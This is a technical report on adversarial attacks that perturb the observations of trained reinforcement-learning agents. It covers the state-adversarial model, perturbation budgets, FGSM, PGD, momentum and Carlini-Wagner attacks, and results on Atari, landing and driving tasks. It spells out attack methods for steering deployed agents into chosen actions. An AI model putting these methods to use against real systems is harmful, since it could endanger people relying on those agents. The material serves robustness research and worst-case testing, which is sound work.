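# Steering trained agents by perturbing what they observe: chosen actions, iterative attacks and the measurement of attack strength

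## Trained agents, their observations and what the attacker can change

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent receives a description of its surroundings, acts, and collects a numerical reward that reflects how well the action served the task. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games and Go, to control robots and to drive. Most of these agents use deep neural networks, and a tiny, carefully computed change to their input can produce a completely different output. Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers.

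Two papers showed that agents also have this weakness. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, targeted an agent that was still learning the video game Pong. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, targeted agents that had finished training. They made small changes to the game images before the images reached the agent's network, and scores dropped sharply. In this second setting, the attacker changes neither the game nor the agent's weights. Researchers call this a state-space attack, although the attacker alters the agent's observation, not the state of the world.

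### The agent and its environment

At each discrete time step $t$, the agent receives an observation of the environment's true state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. In Behzadan and Munir's version of Pong, the observation is a stack of four consecutive grey images, because a single image would not show which way the ball is moving. The agent can move up, move down or stand still, and the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero while play continues.

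A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that the agent picks action $a$ when it observes $s$. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. Many training methods and attacks also use the action-value function $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. When the ball in Pong is heading for the bottom of the screen, $Q$ should be higher for "down" than for "up".

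A Q-network estimates a $Q$ value for each action from an observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. A policy network outputs a probability for each action, or the mean of a normal distribution when actions are continuous quantities such as motor forces, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. Anyone with either network's weights can compute the gradient of its outputs with respect to the observation, which measures how much a small change in each pixel or sensor reading would raise or lower each output.

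### Acting on a false observation

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formal model of the attack, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. This model adds an attacker $\nu$ to the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The attacker may replace the agent's observation of a state $s$ with any observation in a set $B(s)$.

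Each time step then runs as follows. The environment is in state $s$. The attacker replaces it, for the agent's eyes only, with some $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$. The environment moves on from $s$, not from $\nu(s)$. The expected return from state $s$ under a fixed attacker therefore satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big)$$

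where $R$ is the reward function. The false observation enters this equation at a single point, inside the policy. Everything else runs on the truth.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that reads its position from GPS and plans a route to its goal. If the reading is slightly to one side of the car's true position, a route that would be safe from the reported position can take the car into a wall. The error changes only the reading, not the wall's position or the car's steering. A faulty sensor could produce the same error without an attacker. The attacker in the model represents the worst error that the set $B(s)$ permits.

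Zhang and colleagues use a three-state environment to show how much damage this can do. The best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. An attacker who reports the first state as the second, and the other two as the first, makes this policy choose the wrong action every time, so the agent receives no reward. An agent that acts at random is unaffected and does better. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one, but this is not guaranteed under attack, and sometimes no policy is best in every state. However, Zhang and colleagues bound the lost return by how far the agent's action probabilities can shift within $B(s)$.

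A partially observable Markov decision process models imperfect observations by assigning each observation a probability given the true state. Zhang and colleagues object that such probabilities cannot express a worst case. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) use this framework in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, and include the attacker in the observation function. The two treatments agree as long as the attacker follows one fixed rule, but they differ when the attacker can respond to a new policy with a new rule, because then no single observation function describes what the agent will observe.

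### Norms and budgets

The problem would be trivial if the attacker could show the agent anything, so most papers define $B(s)$ by limiting the size of the perturbation, the change added to one observation, to a budget $\epsilon$. There are several ways to measure this size. The maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$) is the largest absolute change to any one number in the observation. The Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The sum norm ($\ell_1$) is the sum of the absolute changes.

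Huang and colleagues match the limits on the perturbation so that they can compare the three norms. For an observation of $d$ numbers, they allow a perturbation of up to $\epsilon$ in the maximum norm, $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ in the Euclidean norm and $\epsilon d$ in the sum norm. With three numbers and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limits are 0.010, about 0.0173 and 0.030.

| Perturbation | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm | Sum norm | Within the limit of |
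|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.010, −0.010, +0.010) | 0.010 | 0.0173 | 0.030 | all three norms |
| (+0.017, 0, 0) | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 | Euclidean and sum |
| (+0.030, 0, 0) | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | sum only |

A maximum-norm limit lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while a sum-norm limit lets it concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. The difference grows with the size of the image. Huang and colleagues' agents receive four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the maximum-norm limit permits an invisible change to every pixel, whereas the matching sum-norm limit permits turning about 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, their sum-norm attack drew a fake ball below the real one. They found sum-norm attacks the most damaging for a given $\epsilon$, but the matched limits favour that result because the sum-norm attacker can use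 any perturbation that the maximum or Euclidean limit allows, as well as others.

The maximum norm has become the usual measure of perturbation size. Zhang and colleagues allow changes of up to 1/255 per pixel in Atari games, which is one step in an 8-bit image, and 0.075 per normalised sensor reading for a simulated hopping robot. These limits are meaningful only relative to the scale of the observation, so budgets from different tasks are not comparable.

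A budget also measures only the size of a change, regardless of how the change affects the observation's meaning. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of image-based attacks in particular. In a driving simulator, a perturbation of up to 15/255 per pixel adds visible noise, but the pedestrians at the crossing are still easy to see. The paper's own attack removes the norm limit and uses an image generator to produce a realistic view of the same crossing without the pedestrians. The criticism applies less to an agent that receives a handful of sensor readings, because a small shift in a GPS coordinate does change its meaning, as the example of the car and the wall shows.

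### What lies outside the setting

The terminology is loose. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "state space" attacks to cover tampering with the environment as well as with observations. The difference matters because, as Schott and colleagues point out, an altered observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas an altered environment does so whatever the agent decides. If an attacker changes the speed of the traffic around a self-driving car that is changing lanes, the car ends up in a different situation even though it observed everything correctly.

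Action-space attacks alter the agent's action after the agent has chosen it. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) add a bounded perturbation directly to the chosen action, which in a physical machine would mean tampering with its motors or steering. Such an attacker can set the steering angle a few degrees off. An attacker who controls only observations has a harder task, because they must find a permitted input that makes the agent's own network output the wrong angle, and such an input may not exist.

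Rewards matter mainly during training. An attacker who falsifies them teaches the agent the wrong policy, but an agent with fixed weights no longer uses them. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes poisoning, which corrupts training, from evasion, which feeds altered inputs to a deployed model. Behzadan and Munir's attack has features of both. It alters only observations, but does so while the agent is learning, so the false images shape the agent's weights.

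The hardest case to separate from a state-space attack is an opponent who misleads the agent through ordinary moves. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against fixed agents in simulated robot contests. In one game, a runner must get past a blocker. The trained blocker never stands up and falls to the ground in contorted positions, yet the runner loses 86% of the time. When they replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical position, the same runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning through what the runner observed and not by getting in its way. Every observation was still accurate, because the blocker changed the true state by moving its body. This makes the contest a two-player game and not a state-space attack.

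Gleave and colleagues chose this setting because they doubt that real attackers can usually edit an agent's inputs. A pedestrian, for example, can step into a camera's view but cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels. This is a fair objection to treating state-space attacks as predictions of what criminals will do, but it matters less when the attacks are used as worst-case tests.

### What the attacker knows

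In a white-box attack, the attacker has the agent's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and must work from the agent's behaviour or from the gradients of a surrogate, which is a copy or imitation of the agent. Under NIST's stricter definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it, and attacks in between are "gray-box". Some attacks that the reinforcement-learning literature calls black-box are gray-box by these definitions. In one of Huang and colleagues' black-box tests, for example, the attacker knows the training environment, the algorithm and the network architecture, and lacks only the random starting weights.

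Besides knowing the agent, the attacker must intercept the sensor's observations before they reach the agent. Behzadan and Munir assume an attacker who can predict upcoming states, act faster than the agent samples its surroundings, or delay the observation. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker can access the true state in real time.

### Three meanings of "multi-step"

Papers use the word "step" for different things. One is an iteration, a single update of the perturbation to one observation. A single-step attack computes one gradient and stops. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient at each new point, keeping the perturbation within the budget. When Zhang and colleagues report a "10-step" attack on Atari agents, they mean ten iterations per observation, all before the agent's next move.

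"Multi-step" can also mean that the attacker alters observations at several time steps of an episode. This is independent of the number of iterations. For example, an attacker could compute one gradient at each of a thousand time steps, or fifty gradients at a single time step.

Finally, it can mean planning ahead. A short-sighted attack ("myopic" in most papers) optimises each time step by itself, however many iterations it uses. A planning attacker might accept little damage now to do more later. Lee and colleagues compare the two for action-space attacks. Their look-ahead attack simulates the coming time steps and divides one overall budget among them, and it did significantly more damage than their short-sighted attack with the same resources. Choosing perturbations over a whole episode is itself a decision problem, and an attacker can train a second policy to solve it.

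### Choosing the action

Many attacks aim only to make the agent do something other than what it would have done. Action induction is more demanding: the attacker picks a particular action $a^\dagger$ and looks for a permitted observation that makes the agent take it. Against a Q-network, this means finding an $\hat s$ in $B(s)$ for which

$$\arg\max_a Q(\hat s, a) = a^\dagger$$

Against a policy network, the attacker instead tries to make $\pi(a^\dagger \mid \hat s)$ as large as possible.

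Inducing the same action at every time step is often a poor plan. A Pong agent that always moves up will sometimes meet the ball by accident. An attacker who wants it to miss must choose "up" when the ball is low and "down" when it is high. This report uses "adaptive action induction", which is not an established name, for action induction in which the attacker picks $a^\dagger$ at each time step based on the current situation. Behzadan and Munir's "policy induction" works this way. The attacker first trains a policy on their own reward function, then at each time step computes a perturbation to induce the action that this policy would take. The target in their work was still learning, but the same procedure for choosing actions can be used against an agent with fixed weights.

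Security researchers usually use "adaptive" differently, to describe an attack that someone has redesigned with knowledge of a particular defence. "Defence-aware" is a clearer name, because such an attack may induce the same action at every time step or no particular action at all.

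## Random noise, one gradient step and many gradient steps

An attacker who wants to change an agent's action must find a perturbation within the budget that does so. For a stack of four Atari images, this means choosing 28,224 small numbers. The attacker could choose them at random or, with access to the agent's weights, compute a gradient and push every pixel in the direction that helps change the action, either once or many times in smaller steps. On image inputs, one gradient step is usually far more effective than random noise. Taking many steps is sometimes much more effective than taking one, but it can also make no difference.

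### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose that the attacker wants to raise a score that is a weighted sum of the observation's numbers:

$$g(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

A perturbation $\eta$ changes this score by $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$. A maximum-norm budget lets the attacker set each $\eta_i$ anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, regardless of the others, so they can maximise each term separately. The best choice is $+\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative:

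$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w), \qquad g(x+\eta) - g(x) = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

With weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and a budget of 0.01, the best perturbation is (+0.01, −0.01, +0.01), which raises the score by 0.008.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if an input has $n$ numbers and the average size of a weight is $m$, this moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. Doubling the number of pixels therefore doubles the effect, although no single pixel changes more than before.

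A neural network is not a weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one close to any given input. Let $J(x)$ be a loss that grows as the network's output gets worse. For a small perturbation,

$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i \eta_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the same argument gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))$$

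The attacker runs the network forwards once and backwards once, and the perturbation is finished.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of handwritten digits. One was a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s. Because this model is linear, the method finds the worst permitted perturbation exactly, and a budget of a quarter of the pixel range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations attributed the vulnerability to extreme irregularity.

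### Why random noise does so little

Now suppose that the attacker draws each $\eta_i$ at random, uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. This noise uses the same budget. Positive and negative contributions cancel, so the average change in the score is zero. Each $\eta_i$ has variance $\epsilon^2/3$, and the change in the score therefore has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{3}} \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

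The sign step is larger than this by a factor of $\sqrt{3}\,\lVert w\rVert_1 / \lVert w\rVert_2$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is their Euclidean norm. If the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the factor is about $\sqrt{6n/\pi}$, which is about 230 for 84 × 84 × 4 pixels.

A random perturbation would thus have to be 230 standard deviations from its average to match one sign step, which will never happen. The attacker could instead make the noise stronger, but to match a sign step with a budget of 0.001, typical noise would need an amplitude of about 0.23. That is nearly a quarter of the range from black to white, and anyone looking at the screen would notice it.

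The factor depends on the size of the observation. For an agent that receives eight sensor readings, the same formula gives about 4, so the effect of noise is much closer to that of a gradient step. The factor also falls if a few inputs have most of the influence.

Experiments on Atari agents match the calculation. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, attacked agents that played Breakout, Freeway and Pong, with budgets of up to 0.01. Random noise caused no significant drop in return, while FGSM reduced it by up to 100%. Noise can still change which action the agent chooses when it rates two almost equally, but this usually reduces the return only slightly.

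Training on random noise gives little protection against adversarial attacks for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the FGSM perturbations, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM images, depending on the type of noise. Training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%.

### The first tests on trained agents

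The attack on a classifier needs the correct label to compute the loss, but nobody supplies an agent with the correct action. Huang and colleagues solved this in 2017 by assuming that the agent plays well. They treated the agent's preferred action $a^*$ as the correct one and used the loss

$$J(x) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$$

Raising this loss makes the agent less likely to choose $a^*$.

Q-networks posed another problem because a tiny change in the image almost never alters which action has the highest value, so the gradient of the choice is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues converted the $Q$ values into probabilities with the softmax function, which changes smoothly and gives higher values higher probabilities. They used these probabilities only to compute the perturbation.

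They tested agents on four games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, which trains a Q-network, and with A3C and TRPO, which train policy networks. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights, attacked up to three of the best, and averaged the score over ten episodes. In many cases, a perturbation with a maximum norm of 0.001 cut the agent's score by at least half. The DQN agents were the most vulnerable.

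A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the image cannot store it. The attacker must instead alter the decimal numbers that enter the network. Someone who can only tamper with an ordinary image file would need to make larger changes.

Huang and colleagues also used perturbations computed from one agent's gradients to attack another agent. The attack was weaker when the second agent had different starting weights, and weaker still when it had been trained with a different algorithm. Even so, it reduced the score significantly in most games, particularly at larger budgets. In most cases, sum-norm perturbations lost little of their effect when transferred between algorithms. Two agents trained for the same task evidently respond to similar features of the image, so keeping the weights secret offers only partial protection.

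They chose FGSM because it needs little computation, and accepted that it would sometimes fail where a slower attack would succeed. The drops in score are therefore a lower bound on how much an attacker could harm these agents' performance.

Their loss also has a limitation that more computation cannot remove, because it measures how far the agent has moved from its preferred action but not how much the replacement action reduces expected return. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a single-step attack, but its loss accounts for this reduction. Its agents have an actor network, which chooses the action, and a critic network, which estimates that action's $Q$ value. The attacker follows the gradient of the critic's estimate back through the actor to the observation. This gives the direction in which changing the observation would most reduce the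 expected return of the agent's action.

### When a full step overshoots

FGSM relies on a linear approximation, which can break down before the step ends. Take an observation of two numbers and write the perturbation as $(x_1, x_2)$, with a budget of 1 for each number. Suppose that the attacker's loss is

$$L = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 - 2\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

and that the agent changes its action when $L$ exceeds 0.6. The loss rises with both numbers until their sum reaches 1. Beyond that line, it falls.

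At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0.5), and its sign is (1, 1). A full step therefore lands on (1, 1), where $L$ is −0.5, so the attack has lowered the loss from its starting value. Yet successful perturbations fill about 11% of the permitted square, so random noise would succeed roughly once in nine tries.

If the attacker moves each number by 0.25 at a time and recomputes the gradient after each move, the second move reaches (0.5, 0.5), where $L$ is 0.75 and the action flips. Starting from (0.5, −0.5) works even better, because the second move then reaches the highest loss in the square.

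| Attack | Points reached | $L$ at those points |
|---|---|---|
| One full step from (0, 0) | (1, 1) | −0.5 |
| Steps of 0.25 from (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375, 0.75 |
| Steps of 0.25 from (0.5, −0.5) | (0.75, −0.25), (1, 0) | 0.625, 1.0 |

Many real networks consist of linear pieces joined at an angle, like the two pieces of $L$. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in image classifiers, a line in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more of these pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper presents this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

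On the other hand, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved in a straight line from an original image to an altered image that fooled the network, and found that the score of the wrong class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The findings are compatible, since a path can have many slight bends and still climb steadily. Together they suggest why a single long step often works but sometimes fails.

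### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard iterative attack. The attacker chooses a budget $\epsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a maximum number of iterations $K$. For an observation $s$, the attack then runs as follows:

1. Start at $x^0 = s$, or at a random point within the budget.
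2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point $x^k$. In later iterations, this differs from the gradient at $s$.
3. Move every number by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the permitted set. Under a maximum-norm budget, this means clipping each number to the range from $s_i - \epsilon$ to $s_i + \epsilon$. For an image, the attacker also clips it to the range of valid pixel values.
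5. Return to the second line, and stop after $K$ iterations or as soon as the agent's action changes.

In one formula, with $\Pi_{B(s)}$ for the projection,

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{B(s)}\big(x^k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^k))\big)$$

PGD takes steps that increase the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to descent on the negative of the loss. With one iteration, a step size of $\epsilon$ and a start at $s$, PGD is the same as FGSM.

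Whether an iterative attack succeeds can depend on its stopping rule. In the two-number example, an attacker who continues from (0.5, 0.5) moves to (0.75, 0.75), where the loss is only 0.125, and then returns on the next step. (At the bend, this assumes the usual software convention that the slope of $\max(0, z)$ at zero is zero.) The attacker alternates between these two points indefinitely, so the outcome depends on where they stop. Keeping the best point found so far avoids this problem.

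The step size also matters. If $\alpha = \epsilon/K$ and the attack starts at $s$, a pixel can reach the edge of its range only if every iteration pushes it the same way. With a larger step size, a pixel can reach the edge sooner, and later iterations can still adjust it. Mądry and colleagues used 40 iterations with a step size of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3 on handwritten digits, and seven with a step size of 2 for a budget of 8 on small colour photographs.

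On a linear model, taking many gradient steps instead of one doesn't help, because the gradient is the same everywhere. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) compares FGSM and PGD on logistic regression, and the model's performance under the two attacks is identical to four decimal places at every attack strength. The paper also tests a small neural network, whose balanced accuracy (which gives each class equal weight) at the largest strength was 62.77% under FGSM and 62.75% under PGD.

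The benefit of iterating on a curved loss depends on whether successive moves work together. If $u_1, \dots, u_K$ are the moves, the total distance travelled satisfies

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i u_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert u_i \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \langle u_i, u_j \rangle$$

How far PGD moves an input depends on the directions of its steps. Ten steps of length 1 cover a distance of 10 if they all point the same way, but only about 3.2 if they are at right angles to one another, and opposing steps cancel. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) analyses PGD in this way. It reports that step directions are stable from one iteration to the next for networks trained by supervised learning, on examples with known answers, but unstable or opposing for networks trained by reinforcement learning. If this holds for agents in general, additional iterations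 should help an attacker less than results on image classifiers suggest.

### Restarts and momentum

A gradient attack moves toward a local maximum that depends on where it starts, so it can miss stronger perturbations. The simplest remedy is to run it from several random points within the perturbation budget and keep the best result. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against networks trained to resist attacks.

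To see how much stronger an attack could get, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attacker who uses only gradients would find much better perturbations than PGD does. The experiments support this conjecture but don't prove it, and the researchers acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

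Small differences in loss can nevertheless change how robust a network appears. Mądry and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that had trained on PGD images, at a budget of 0.3:

| Attack | Iterations | Starting points | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

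Forty iterations from 20 starting points reduced accuracy more than 100 iterations from one. Without this training, the same type of network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM alone, so an iterative attack could not reduce it much further.

Researchers have begun to use restarts on agents as well. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) warns that a single random start can underestimate the worst case. It tests four agents finding their way across a small grid while PGD alters their observations, and reports the lowest success rate from five sets of 30 episodes, each set with fresh random starts. For undefended agents, this rate was 72.5% at a budget of 0.20 and 42.5% at 0.30. Choosing the best of five perturbations for every observation would be a stronger attack, because under the paper's method a poor start at one step can still make the attack fail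 in that episode.

Momentum helps in a different way. The attacker moves according to a running total of past gradients, and not just the current one:

$$g_k = \mu\, g_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{k-1})}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^{k-1}) \rVert_1}, \qquad x^k = \Pi_{B(s)}\big(x^{k-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_k)\big)$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient to keep at each step. Dividing each new gradient by its sum norm stops one large gradient from dominating the total.

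In the two-number example, momentum stops the attacker from going back and forth. With $\mu = 1$ and a start at (0, 0), the running total moves them past the bend to (1, 1). The gradients there gradually reduce the second number, and at the eighth iteration the attacker reaches (1, 0), the best point in the square. Plain PGD from the same start would never reach it.

*Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) lists several other variants. One randomly shifts, scales or rotates the image before computing each gradient. Another uses Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum that evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current point. Both came from work on image classifiers.

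### Looking for the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and try to do as much damage as possible within it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen output. Their attack minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c\, f(s+\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $f$ measures how far the network is from giving the chosen output, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two goals. For a Q-network and a chosen action $a^\dagger$, the natural version of their measure is

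$$f(\hat s) = \max\Big(\max_{a \ne a^\dagger} Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^\dagger),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

With $\kappa = 0$, this reaches zero once no other action has a higher value than $a^\dagger$. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attacker continue until the value of $a^\dagger$ exceeds that of every other action by at least $\kappa$.

The attacker needs a value of $c$ large enough for the attack to change the output, but too large a value makes the perturbation bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest value that succeeded, narrowing the range with each round. In their tests they used 20 rounds, each with 10,000 iterations of Adam, an optimiser that combines momentum with an adjustable step size for each input.

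Carlini and Wagner also needed to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping can disrupt an optimiser that uses earlier steps to compute the next one, because it moves the point after the optimiser has updated it. They instead wrote each pixel as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$ and optimised $w_i$, which keeps the pixel valid for any value of $w_i$. Like Mądry and colleagues, they suggested using several random starting points to avoid poor solutions.

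Of the seven measures they compared for $f$, the best produced perturbations about three times smaller than the worst. One difficulty with measures based on probabilities is that their gradient is almost zero while the network is confident. That gradient averaged about one millionth near the original images and one half near the successful adversarial images, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search. The sign step in FGSM and PGD mostly avoids this problem because it ignores the size of the gradient.

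In the two-number example, the smallest successful perturbation lies just beyond (0.48, 0.24) and has a Euclidean length of about 0.54. The PGD solution at (0.5, 0.5) has a length of 0.71. The smaller perturbation is harder to notice, but it is only just large enough to change the action, so a little rounding could undo it. Carlini and Wagner had this problem with real images, which store brightness as whole numbers. They rounded each result and, if rounding broke the attack, adjusted individual pixels until it worked again.

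### One step against many on trained agents

In *ACADIA*, Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues (2022) compared the attacks on Q-networks in three Atari games, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 iterations of PGD. In one set of tests, they picked a random action at every time step and tried to induce it. In another, they tried to make the agent take any action except its preferred one. They also attacked agents trained with RADIAL, a method for making agents resist perturbations.

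| Agent | Chosen action induced, FGSM | Chosen action induced, PGD | Return when any other action will do, FGSM | Return when any other action will do, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 35% | 100% | −21 | −21 |
| Pong, RADIAL | 16% | 72% | +20.7 | −20.9 |
| BankHeist | 66% | 100% | 0 | 6 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL | 47% | 78% | 0 | 2.3 |
| RoadRunner | 43% | 76% | 100 | 200 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL | 85% | 89% | 247 | 17 |

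Iteration makes an attack much better at inducing a particular action. On undefended Pong, PGD succeeded every time and FGSM about a third of the time. This difference doesn't show in the return, because a Pong score cannot go below −21 and almost any steady stream of wrong moves loses every point. Even when Ali and colleagues tried to induce random actions, the agent scored −20.7 under FGSM and −20.6 under PGD.

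The defended Pong agent won nearly every point under FGSM but lost nearly every point under PGD, so someone who had tested it only with FGSM would have thought it safe. Not every game showed this pattern, since FGSM reduced the defended BankHeist agent's return to zero.

Momentum helped where PGD did poorly, raising the rate of induced actions on undefended RoadRunner from 76% to 96%. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed far more iterations than PGD with or without momentum. On undefended Pong, it induced the chosen action only 16% of the time with 20 iterations but every time with 1,000. Against the defended Pong agent, its success rate was 16% even with 1,000 iterations. Ali and colleagues also ran the attacks on a simulated walking robot, where the undefended agent's return was 52 under FGSM and 71 under PGD, so iterating did not strengthen the attack there.

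Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found similarly small differences on Seaquest. They trained a second policy to decide at which time steps to attack, and used FGSM, PGD or the Carlini-Wagner method to compute the perturbation. Their measure of success combines how often an attack changes the action, how few attacks the attacker needs, and how much the attack lowers the agent's score. Higher numbers are better for the attacker. On Seaquest, FGSM scored 0.80, PGD 0.81 and Carlini-Wagner 0.69. These are averages of three tests, so a gap of 0.01 means little. The gap between FGSM and PGD was wider on Pong, where FGSM scored 0.85 and PGD 0.98.

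Carlini-Wagner's result was low even though it is by far the most laborious of the three methods. Li and colleagues think its perturbations were too small for the second policy to learn from. It was also at a disadvantage because it is designed to find the smallest change that works, and the test gives no credit for small changes.

Measured by game score, the ranking of the attacks depended on how the agent had been trained. Li and colleagues further trained a Seaquest agent on PGD perturbations and attacked it again. Its score of 1,400 fell to 980 under FGSM, 1,080 under PGD and 950 under Carlini-Wagner. PGD did the least damage, probably because the agent had trained against it.

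The benchmark *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) shows the largest differences between agents. It tests attacks in LunarLander, a simulated landing with eight sensor readings, and in a highway-driving simulator, and measures the return across budgets from 0 to 0.05 as a fraction of the unattacked return. On LunarLander, a DQN agent kept 0.793 of its return under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD, so the single step did more damage. An agent trained with SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions, kept 0.967 under FGSM but only 0.590 under PGD. On the highway, neither attack had much effect on any agent, and the undefended results lay between 0.969 and 1.004.

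Mohan and colleagues suggest that one gradient step was enough to push the DQN agent across the boundaries between its actions, while repeated steps worked better against the smoother SAC policy. Their settings may also explain the DQN result. They used ten iterations with a step size of one tenth of the budget, so a sensor reading whose gradient changed sign along the way would usually end up well short of the limit. FGSM always moves every reading with a nonzero gradient the full distance. The loss also matters, because pushing an agent further from its preferred action does not necessarily make it land worse. Their agent trained with the PPO algorithm even improved on LunarLander under both attacks, but it had landed so badly before that its result is weak evidence about either.

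In these tests, extra iterations matter most when the attacker wants one particular action or when the agent has been trained to resist attacks. Against an undefended agent in a game where any mistake sharply lowers the score, a single FGSM step often lowers it as far as it can go. A defended agent that withstands many iterations may still be vulnerable, because its gradients may have misled the attack.

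### Attacking while the agent runs

Each iteration takes time, and the environment may change before the attack finishes. Ali and colleagues timed their attacks on undefended Pong agents, using a CPU without a GPU. For untargeted attacks, which aim to cause any wrong action, FGSM took about 6 milliseconds per perturbation, PGD with 20 iterations took 94, and Carlini-Wagner with 1,000 iterations took 716.

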